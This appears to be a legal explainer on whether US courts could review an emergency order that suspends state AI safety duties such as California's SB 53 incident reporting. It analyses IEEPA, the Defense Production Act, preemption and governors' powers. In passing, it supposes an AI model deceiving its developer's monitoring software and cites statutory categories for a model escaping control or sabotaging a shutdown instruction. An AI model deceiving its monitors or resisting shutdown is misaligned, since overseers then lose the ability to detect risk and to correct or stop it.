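# Can courts review an emergency order that suspends AI safety duties? United States and Philippine law

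## Which AI safety duties exist, and what suspending them would mean

An emergency suspension is an official order that temporarily lifts, waives or delays a legal duty without repealing the law that imposes it. Governments have used such orders in floods, epidemics and wars. Since 2025, three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI systems to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and, in Illinois, pay for outside audits. If a president or a governor declared an emergency and lifted those duties, somebody would probably sue to restore them. The judge would then have to decide whether the court may review the order at all and, if so, how closely.

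Suppose a company in California discovers on a Monday that one of its models has been deceiving the company's monitoring software, outside any test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. State law gives the company 15 days to report this. That Thursday, an official cites a cyber crisis abroad and signs an emergency order excusing AI developers from filing incident reports for the next 90 days. The company files nothing. One of its safety engineers thinks the crisis is a pretext. Can she, or anyone else, get a judge to review whether it is?

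As of early December 2026, no government appears to have suspended a frontier AI safety duty by emergency order, so the answer has to come from statutes and from what courts did in other emergencies. The answer also depends on the country. American federal courts leave some disputes to the elected branches under the political question doctrine. The drafters of the 1987 Philippine Constitution deliberately narrowed that doctrine, so Philippine judges can decide questions that an American judge might decline.

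### Three state laws

Most binding AI safety duties in the United States come from state law, and only California's are in force. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

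A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months.

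Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its output) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer, as in the invented case, counts even without injury, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

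Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state Attorney General can sue to collect. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but owes no civil penalty under the chapter, so an order suspending its duty to report incidents would have little effect beyond changing its legal position.

New York's counterpart, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting section, as the New York State Senate publishes it, gives a developer 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance reference page, lists the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger as California's. Under the New York State Senate's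 *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Suspending that duty would remove a condition on operating in the state, whereas suspending a reporting duty would only cut off information. The Act creates no private right of action, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) shows, so a citizen cannot use it to sue a developer for a violation.

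Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers retain an independent third party to audit their compliance. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 according to Skadden, or a day later according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Latham account puts the revenue threshold for the audit at $500 million and the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and reports that, again, only the Attorney General can enforce the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start of the disclosure and whistleblower duties, and 1 January 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties. An emergency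 order issued in 2027 could therefore postpone the first required audit, but no required audit would yet be under way for it to interrupt.

California's AI developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed law, defines the responsible "Agency" as the state's emergency management and homeland security office. The executive branch that declares an AI emergency may therefore also hold the best evidence of whether one exists. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so a plaintiff there cannot get them simply by requesting them.

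### Little federal law to suspend

Congress has passed no comprehensive safety statute for frontier AI. The federal commitment that exists is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a political promise that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described the accord as "morally binding"; *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) explained that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company can therefore abandon it without breaking the law, and a president who revoked it would not be suspending a legal duty.

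Two pending bills would create federal duties. The larger is the US Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties, led by Jay Obernolte of California, and as of 9 September showed no action since the bill's referral to committee on 23 July. The sponsors' text of 22 July would require large frontier developers to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Any frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief in one, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verification organization to report at least every six months on whether their safety measures are adequate.

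The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is a shorter bill in the US Congress that deals mostly with shutting down AI systems. Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very expensive AI systems would have to keep the technical ability to shut those systems down. They would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days, including a system's sabotage of a shutdown instruction. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to congressional records.

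Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act contains a clause that lets an official waive the safety duties in an emergency or for national security. Three provisions of the FRONTIER Act come close to a waiver. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, may delay publishing its transparency report if it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time of the release. A developer may also redact passages to protect national security if it gives the department an unredacted copy. These two provisions withhold information from the public but still require developers to give it to the government, so they don't lift the duty. The third provision allows the thresholds to be raised so that the law covers fewer companies. This could in effect waive the duties for companies that are no longer covered, but a change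 takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations, so it is poorly suited to an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar but looser provision, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security would rewrite the definitions of who and what the act covers by rule every year.

If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would probably shift the problem from state law to federal law. Its section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Lawyers would dispute whether "new" covers the California, New York and Illinois laws, which would all predate the Act. But if those laws were preempted, the main duties would be in one federal statute, and the federal government could try to suspend them nationwide with a single order.

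### Four acts that look alike

Suspension is easy to confuse with three other government actions, and courts treat each one differently.

Suspending SB 53's reporting rule would temporarily stop it from binding companies. A company that did not report during the 90 days would not have violated the rule, and the duty would return without a new vote when the order lapsed. SB 53 contains no emergency waiver, so the power to suspend the rule would have to come from another law, such as one granting a governor general emergency powers. SB 53 also does not say what happens to a 15-day deadline that an order interrupts, so the order would have to specify whether the company must still report after the suspension ends.

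Repeal removes the duty altogether, and ordinarily only the legislature can do it. For example, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the first version of the law and replaced it with a new text. That repeal didn't require an emergency, and a court would review it as a statute.

Declining to enforce leaves the duty in place and takes away the consequence. In California this would be simple, because only one official can seek the penalty. For the developer the next few months might look exactly like a suspension. They would not look the same to the safety engineer. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who handle critical-incident risk if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority, with reasonable cause, that their company has violated the Act. If the Attorney General merely sits still, the company is still violating the Act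 and her disclosure keeps that protection. If a valid order has suspended the duty, there is no violation to disclose, and she has to fall back on the statute's other ground, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A later Attorney General could also change course and sue over old violations, subject to time limits, but could hardly do so for a period when the duty did not bind. (Non-enforcement raises its own obstacles for anyone who wants to sue, too.)

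Using emergency power to halt an AI system is the opposite of suspending a safety duty, since it puts a new restraint on the developer. Both federal bills would grant this power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or something milder, after determining that a covered incident has occurred. *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, quotes a supporter who presents this authority as a way to act when a serious incident happens. The FRONTIER Act describes an emergency order as "suspending" a developer's work, so a headline about an emergency AI suspension could mean that the government has either tightened or loosened its control.

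The FRONTIER Act would also make its halting procedure the only way for any federal officer, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would protect developers from shutdowns ordered outside that procedure, but it would not cover orders that loosen developers' duties. A president who wanted to suspend the Act's reporting rules would therefore look to general emergency statutes, and the clause would not directly help anyone challenging the suspension.

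Before calling anything a suspension, a litigant should also check whether the duty applied in the first place and whether the order covers every source of it. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, or where federal law overrides it. A secrecy term in a defense contract might therefore remove a California reporting duty without an emergency finding. SB 53 also penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework, which must cover how the company responds to critical safety incidents. If a company has promised in its framework to report incidents to the state, an order that suspends only the reporting section may leave that promise binding.

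### Justiciability, reviewability and deference

Justiciability depends on whether a dispute is the kind a court can decide. If the safety engineer asks a judge to declare the governor's AI policy foolish, the court cannot decide the dispute, however good her evidence, because there is no legal rule for judging foolishness. Whether a statute gave the governor power to sign the order is an ordinary legal question, although officials may still argue that part of it belongs to the elected branches.

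Reviewability concerns whether, and on what grounds, a court may examine a particular official act. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Secretary issue a provisional order halting a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. The developer could get a hearing before the Secretary, but no court could review the provisional order until a final one followed, except on a constitutional claim. Whether the order was lawful is a question suited to a court, but the bill would delay review, perhaps permanently if the provisional order expired without a final one.

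Deference is the weight that a judge, having agreed to hear a case, gives to the executive's view of the facts and the danger. Under the same bill, a court could set aside a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Even if a judge read the technical evidence and thought that the model was probably safe, the order would stand if the Secretary's contrary reading was reasonable and lawful. The possibility of judicial review is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a government can lose every argument about whether the court may hear the case and still win on deference.

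The review procedures in both bills are designed for a developer that the government has stopped. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would let the developer petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Neither bill has a procedure for a person who objects because the government excused a developer from its duties. That person would have to rely on general law.

### The questions a court meets, in order

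A judge considering a suspension order would usually take the questions in roughly this sequence. Some cases end at the first or second question, and courts sometimes change the sequence.

1. What power does the official claim? The order has to rest on a statute or a constitutional clause that reaches this duty. A governor's authority over a state law and a president's authority in a national emergency come from different places, and having one does not imply the other.

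2. Who may sue? The developer has just received a favor and has little reason to complain. The plaintiff has to be somebody else with enough at stake, a requirement that lawyers call standing, and in US federal courts that means a concrete injury that a ruling could redress.

3. Is the issue political? The government may argue that the elected branches alone decide whether an emergency exists. The American and Philippine answers differ most here.

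4. Is the emergency real? This goes to the emergency finding, the executive's determination that facts amounting to an emergency exist. In the invented case, it asks whether there is a cyber crisis abroad and whether it is the sort of event that the statute has in mind.

5. Do the facts support this order? A crisis can be genuine and have nothing to do with incident reports. The government would have to connect the two, for instance by showing that the reports could leak to an attacker, and the court would decide how much proof to demand.

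6. What relief is possible? A court can declare the order unlawful, block it, or require an official to reconsider. It cannot deliver a 24-hour warning three months late. For the shortest deadlines, a temporary ruling in the first days may be worth more than a final judgment.

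## Which federal emergency power could lift a safety duty

Suppose the President signed Thursday's order. Before anyone argues about whether the cyber crisis is real, the judge needs to know which law lets a president excuse AI developers from reporting incidents for 90 days. Calling the situation an emergency doesn't identify that law, because Congress has written many separate emergency powers for presidents, at different times and for different problems, and one of them must cover the order.

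### No general power to suspend the law

The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court reasoned that this duty cannot imply a power to forbid the laws' execution. Congress had directed the Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, to credit a firm of mail contractors with whatever sum a Treasury official found to be due. Kendall credited only part of it. His side argued that he answered to the president alone, whose job it was to see the laws executed. The justices upheld an order compelling Kendall to credit the full amount.

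Unlike Kendall, President Truman could cite an emergency. During the Korean War, he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of material for weapons. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that he had no power to do so.

Lawyers remember the case mostly for Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which tied the strength of a president's power to what Congress had done. The power is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized the action. It is uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and Jackson expected those cases to depend more on events than on legal theory. It is weakest when the president defies Congress's express or implied will, because courts can then uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond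 Congress's control.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as drafted, with no waiver clause, a president who suspended its reporting rules would probably be defying Congress. Suspending California's SB 53 is a less clear case because Congress has passed no law about it either way. A challenger would cite the Senate's 99-1 vote in July 2025 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Several justices in *Youngstown* gave weight to a similar event in 1947, when Congress considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and rejected the idea. But the comparison is limited because one chamber's vote to drop a clause is not a decision by Congress about emergencies, and judges are wary of reading much into failed proposals.

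### What a declaration of emergency does

In the 1970s a Senate committee found that four national emergencies declared by presidents were still in effect, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976, which sets out how a president declares, renews and ends a national emergency.

The president declares the emergency in a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act does not define "emergency", but it requires the president to name the statutory provisions under which he intends to act, in the declaration or in a separate published order. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days that continues it. He can end it earlier by proclamation.

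Congress can also end an emergency, though less easily than it first planned. The 1976 text let the two houses do so by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without presenting the measure to the president. Congress rewrote the clause in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency over his objection therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

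As a result, emergencies can last for decades. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that rested on two emergency declarations. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in that case that dozens of emergencies declared under a single statute were still in effect, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that Congress can still refuse to fund the president's actions. Withholding funds would do little to stop a suspension of safety duties, because a suspension costs the government almost nothing to carry out.

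Declaring a national emergency does not itself lift any duty, but it makes available more than a hundred powers that Congress placed in other statutes, each with its own limits. A lawyer reading an emergency order can therefore start with the provisions it cites rather than its account of the crisis. If the order cites only the National Emergencies Act (NEA), it identifies no power to suspend anything. If it cites another statute, that statute determines what the president may do, and to what. Some laws, including several environmental statutes, let a president exempt people from a duty. No federal statute appears to do this for AI safety duties, so the government would have to stretch a general one to cover them.

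### IEEPA and the foreign interest

The invented order mentions a crisis abroad, so the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the obvious candidate. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad and endangers the country's security, foreign relations or economy. The statute, as quoted by the Supreme Court, then lets the president "investigate", "block", "regulate", "direct and compel", "nullify", "void", "prevent or prohibit" many dealings in property, including acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. A foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property.

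A large cyberattack from abroad could well meet IEEPA's threat requirement, but the order would have more trouble meeting the others. The statute covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest", and an incident report that an American company sends to a California state office may involve no such interest. The government could answer that many AI companies have foreign investors. But even if that made a company's models foreign-interest property, IEEPA would give the president power over dealings in the models, and the Thursday order acts on a state law. IEEPA does not list "suspend" or "waive" among the president's powers, or laws among the things those powers cover.

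A more carefully drafted order could prohibit developers from transferring technical information about their models to outsiders, including state agencies, wherever a foreign national has an interest in that information. It would not have to suspend any duty, and IEEPA's text includes both "prohibit" and "transfer." A developer that obeyed could not file a complete report, and IEEPA shields people from liability for acts or omissions in good faith reliance on an order issued under it. This is probably the government's best IEEPA argument, but no court has ruled on it. The order would still not cover developers with no foreign interest in their models. A company could also report that a model deceived its monitoring software without transferring much that would count as property.

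The nearest the Supreme Court has come to approving a suspension under IEEPA is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To settle the hostage crisis, the executive branch had suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran. The Court held that IEEPA's terms did not authorize this, and upheld it anyway. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains, the justices thought that the statute showed Congress's acceptance of broad executive action and reinforced the president's own constitutional powers. (The service is Congress's nonpartisan research office.)

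The government would cite *Dames & Moore*, but the case is a weak fit because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign countries with Congress's knowledge. They have no comparable history of excusing American companies from state safety laws. In 2026 a majority of the Supreme Court also called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow" and treated its holding about IEEPA's terms as a reason to read the statute closely.

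### The tariff litigation

*Learning Resources*, the most important recent ruling on IEEPA, arose from two emergencies that President Trump declared in early 2025, one over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and the other over trade deficits. He imposed tariffs to deal with each. The tariffs were 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10% on goods from nearly every trading partner. The rates changed often, and the total on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. Two small businesses sued in a federal district court in Washington. Five others and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court.

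The trade court ruled against the government in May 2025. It found that the worldwide tariffs went beyond any power to regulate imports that IEEPA gives. It rejected the drug tariffs because IEEPA allows the president to use its powers only to "deal with" the threat he has declared, and the judges read this as requiring a direct link between the measure and the problem. A dam deals with flooding by holding back the river, whereas a tariff on lawful goods only puts pressure on a foreign government, which may then act against drug smuggling. If pressure were enough, the judges reasoned, almost any measure would qualify.

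That reasoning would make the Thursday order harder to defend. The government would have to explain how withholding reports from a California office deals with an attack from abroad. It could argue that the reports describe weaknesses the attacker might exploit, which would be a direct link if true, but California already exempts the reports from its public records law. The trade court's reading has limited authority, though. The federal appeals court affirmed in August 2025 on the meaning of "regulate", and so did the Supreme Court, whose majority did not rule on "deal with". A litigant can cite the trade court as persuasive, but the point isn't settled.

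On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, 6-3, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had claimed in its brief that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency. Chief Justice Roberts mentioned this claim only to show how much power the government was asserting, since an unreviewable declaration would open the way to unlimited tariffs. The Court did not decide the harder question of whether courts can review the emergency finding itself. It didn't need to, because even a genuine emergency cannot supply a power that IEEPA does not contain. Someone challenging a suspension of AI safety duties can therefore win by showing that the statute does not authorize it, without proving that the President invented the crisis.

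The majority gave two reasons. First, the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and a tariff is a tax. The government had conceded that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so the tariffs needed authority from IEEPA. Second, the majority read the words "regulate ... importation" in IEEPA as not including a power to tax. The dictionary the Court used defines "regulate" as controlling something or subjecting it to rules. Many federal statutes let officials regulate, yet the government could not identify one in which that power included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate securities trading, but the government agreed that the agency may not tax that trading. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxation would have made the statute partly unconstitutional.

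The majority then compared "regulate" with IEEPA's other eight verbs, which let a president sanction foreign actors or control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce" but not raise revenue. Justice Elena Kagan noted in her concurrence that the nine verbs combine with 11 kinds of transaction to make 99 possible actions, and that tariffs would have been the only one to raise revenue. No president before 2025 had found a tariff power in IEEPA, and both the majority and Kagan counted that against the government.

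### Six votes and three votes

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive uses a power of vast economic or political significance. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies. People often cite the case for that rule, but only two other justices joined him on it, and the six justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the doctrine to decide the case.

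| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | Does the major questions doctrine count against the president? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes, even in an emergency |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary: ordinary reading is enough |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | No: Congress was clear enough, and the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs |

The government argued that Congress writes emergency statutes broadly on purpose, so that presidents can respond to what nobody foresaw. In a passage that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined, Roberts answered that emergencies offer a pretext for taking Congress's powers, so Congress would use clear language if it meant to give such powers away. He quoted Jackson's warning from *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The Congressional Research Service notes that the parts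 of the opinion without a majority are not binding precedent.

*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) is majority authority against a special exception to the major questions doctrine for domestic emergency statutes. During the COVID-19 emergency, the Education Secretary announced a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student loans under a statute that let him "waive or modify" the legal provisions governing federal student aid. The government argued there, too, that an emergency statute deserves a broad reading. Six justices rejected that argument and held that the statute did not authorize the plan. All six were still on the Court in February 2026. Whether the doctrine applies to a foreign affairs statute such as IEEPA remains open. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would not apply it there. Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, but expressly left aside "other powers that implicate foreign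 affairs".

*Nebraska* is also the best guide to what "waive" means, but it helps a challenger less on that word than on "modify." The Court read "modify" to permit modest adjustments to existing rules, and the loan plan went far beyond that. "Waive" was a closer question, because the word plainly permits an official to drop a requirement. But earlier secretaries had used it to drop particular requirements, such as the rule that a borrower must ask in writing for a pause in payments. The loan plan dropped no identifiable requirement in that sense and replaced the old program with a new one.

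Excusing companies from one filing for 90 days looks a lot like those earlier waivers. If Congress ever gives an official power to "waive" AI safety duties in an emergency, *Nebraska* will be weak authority against a short order that names the duty it lifts, but much stronger against one that uses the same word to replace outside audits with self-certification. Neither IEEPA nor the two pending AI bills currently contain such a waiver power.

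### The dissents, and how much of the ruling turns on tax

In dissent, Kavanaugh started from the same two words, "regulate ... importation", and concluded that tariffs are an ordinary way to regulate imports. President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and an appeals court had upheld it under the same phrase in IEEPA's predecessor. In 1976 the Supreme Court had read a power to "adjust the imports" of a product as covering fees on foreign oil. Congress enacted IEEPA the next year, and Kavanaugh argued that it must have known the phrase would be understood to include tariffs. He also thought it odd that, under the majority's reading, a president may block every import from China but may not charge a one-dollar tariff on any of them.

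Justice Clarence Thomas added a constitutional argument. In his view, Congress may give the president most of its powers over foreign commerce, but not the core legislative power, which is the power to set the rules under which the government can take someone's life, liberty or property. On this view, Congress may not give the president its power to regulate trade among the states.

Neither dissent would help a president much with safety duties. Kavanaugh's case rested on a long history of tariffs as a means of regulating imports, and no such history links IEEPA's verbs to the suspension of state disclosure laws. His foreign affairs argument would help only if the government could show that a report from a California company to a California agency was a foreign affairs matter in the first place. Thomas's line between foreign and domestic commerce could even hurt the government, since SB 53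 is a rule about private conduct at home, with penalties attached. (He was writing about delegating the power to make such rules, and might think differently about a power to lift them.)

The method of *Learning Resources* is the easiest part of the decision to apply to safety duties. All six justices in the majority asked whether the statute's text granted the power, looked at the neighboring words, and checked whether any earlier president had read the statute to grant it. An order using IEEPA to suspend incident reports does badly on all three tests, because IEEPA does not mention lifting legal duties, its other powers concern foreign property, and no president appears to have used it to excuse domestic companies from a safety law.

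Much of the remaining reasoning in the tariff case applies only to taxes. The argument from exports does not apply to safety duties, and neither does the contrast between "regulate" and the specific terms Congress uses for tariffs. A more serious problem for a challenger is that the government conceded in the tariff case that the president had no independent power to impose tariffs. It would make no such concession about responding to a cyberattack. It would argue that the Constitution makes the president responsible for national security and that IEEPA only adds to that authority. *Youngstown* is the main answer, because the Court rejected a similar argument from Truman when he seized steel mills during the Korean War.

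The major questions doctrine may also be a poor fit. Roberts relied on the government's own figures of $4 trillion in deficit reduction and $15 trillion in trade agreements. Few companies are large enough to owe the heavier duties under SB 53, and 90 days without incident reports would save them very little. A challenger could argue that the political significance is vast because the reports concern catastrophic risk, or because the President is displacing state law across a whole industry. Some judges might accept that, but making it the main argument would be unwise, because an ordinary reading of the statute leads to the same result and won the votes of three more justices.

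### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets a president direct private production for national defense. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers of the largest AI models report their training runs and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. He did not need an emergency to do so, because a president may generally withdraw a duty that exists only by presidential order. He cannot withdraw the duties in SB 53, because a legislature enacted them.

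Establishing whether the DPA is in force takes some work, because most of it expires unless Congress renews it, and lately Congress has renewed it for a few months at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records an extension to 30 January 2026, and its 2026 update records another to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, would have moved the date to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap funding act became law in early September, and govinfo's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027* shows that the measure had a division with the same title as the committee's draft.

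Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that the President used the DPA on 22 October, three weeks after its old expiry date, so the Act was very probably still in force in early December 2026. It would then have had only days to run unless Congress extended it again. In late October, the Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed 11 December as the deadline for government funding and several other expiring laws. Anyone litigating after that date would first need to check the Act's expiry clause.

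The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes what the Defense Production Act allows. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when he considers this necessary or appropriate for national defense. Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions, including authority for voluntary agreements with industry. None of these powers lets him waive a company's legal duties. Title I does not currently depend on a declared emergency, but a bill that a House committee approved 41-0 in April 2026 would limit it to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

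Section 707 might still give the government something close to a suspension, because it protects companies that follow DPA orders. No one may be held liable for damages or penalties "for any act or failure to act resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The wording does not limit this protection to federal penalties, so a developer would argue that it covers the fines in SB 53. Section 707 is also one of the few provisions that do not expire with the rest of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the protection applies only to compliance with a rule or order, and the president could not issue new orders under Title I if that title lapsed.

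Suppose the Defense Department uses Title I to make a developer deliver a model for cyber defense ahead of all its other work, and the developer then misses California's 15-day reporting deadline. For section 707 to protect it, the developer would have to show that the missed report resulted from complying with the federal order. That would be hard to show, because the report might take one employee a day and the company could presumably have done both. The developer would have a stronger case if the contract required secrecy about the model's failures, but SB 53 already gives way to a federal contract where the two strictly conflict, so section 707 would add little.

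Courts have been skeptical of similar claims. In April 2020 President Trump signed an order under the DPA aimed at keeping meatpacking plants open during the pandemic. When families of workers who had died after an outbreak at a Tyson Foods plant in Iowa sued under state law, the company argued that it had been acting under federal direction. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), a federal appeals court found that the government had encouraged the company to keep operating but had not directed it to. The court was deciding whether the case belonged in federal court, so it did not interpret section 707. Still, the ruling suggests that a developer would need a specific federal command, rather than a general presidential wish for faster AI.

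A successful section 707 defense removes the penalty for a past failure to meet a safety duty, but it does not suspend the duty itself. This helps the safety engineer, who could still report a violation of SB 53 and rely on that law's protection against retaliation. It is a serious problem for California, because the state could sue, prove that the federal order was unlawful and still collect nothing for the months in which the developer obeyed it.

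### Overriding a state law

The AI safety duties in force today come from California law, so a president who wants to lift them must find a federal power and show that using it displaces state law, which lawyers call preemption. The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but it does not include presidential orders. An order can therefore preempt a state law only if it carries out a power that the Constitution, a federal statute or a treaty gives the president.

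In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this strictly even in foreign affairs. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican nationals because officials had not told them of their right to help from their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply, but Texas applied its own limits on repeat challenges to a conviction. The Supreme Court held that neither the international judgment nor the memorandum was federal law that could override the state's rules. The government had relied on *Dames & Moore*, but the Court confined that case to the settlement of claims against foreign countries.

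A statute would therefore have to authorize the Thursday order, and the order would have to conflict with SB 53. An order that forbade developers to transfer certain information would conflict if a company could not obey both governments. An order stating only that companies "need not" comply with California law would not create that kind of conflict, because a company could still comply. The government would then have to argue that the state law obstructs the purposes of a federal statute, and identify that statute.

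Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, does not fill the gap. It calls for a single national AI policy and opposes state laws that the administration considers burdensome. Its operative parts instruct federal officials and do not ban those laws, though some readers have taken the order for a ban. The Attorney General is to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department is to identify the most burdensome ones. Federal agencies are to look for ways to withhold certain funds from states with such laws. The Federal Communications Commission is to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state rules, and White House staff are to draft legislation.

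Preemption might eventually come from a court decision striking down a state law in one of the task force's suits, a valid agency rule, or a statute like the FRONTIER Act. But the order itself preempts nothing, and its request for legislation is some evidence that the White House knew this. The order does not invoke IEEPA or declare an emergency about state AI laws. A large developer in California that stopped reporting incidents because of Executive Order 14365 would still be breaking state law.

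## When a state governor suspends a state AI safety law

If the governor of California, rather than the President, signed Thursday's order, most of the difficulties with federal emergency powers would disappear. A governor who suspends the state's own law does not need to show that federal law overrides it, or that a foreigner has an interest in any property. Suspension by the governor is also the most direct way to lift the AI safety duties, because they are state law. California, New York and Illinois each have a general emergency law that lets the governor suspend some statutes, but the three laws differ on which statutes, for how long and on what grounds.

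### California: "any regulatory statute"

California's *Government Code section 8558* defines a state of emergency as proclaimed conditions of disaster, or of extreme peril to people and property, within the state. The conditions must be, or be likely to become, beyond the control of any single county or city. The section gives examples such as fire, flood and epidemic, and also covers "other conditions", excluding labor disputes. *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018) added cyberterrorism to the examples.

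The Thursday order cites a cyber crisis abroad, but the peril has to be in California. A governor could probably meet this requirement by describing the threat to the state's hospitals or power grid. An order that described only foreign events could be challenged on its face. Section 8558 also creates a "state of war emergency", which begins without a proclamation when an enemy attacks the country or the federal government warns that an attack is probable or imminent. It is an open question whether a cyberattack counts as such an attack. The answer matters because the power to suspend statutes applies in both kinds of emergency.

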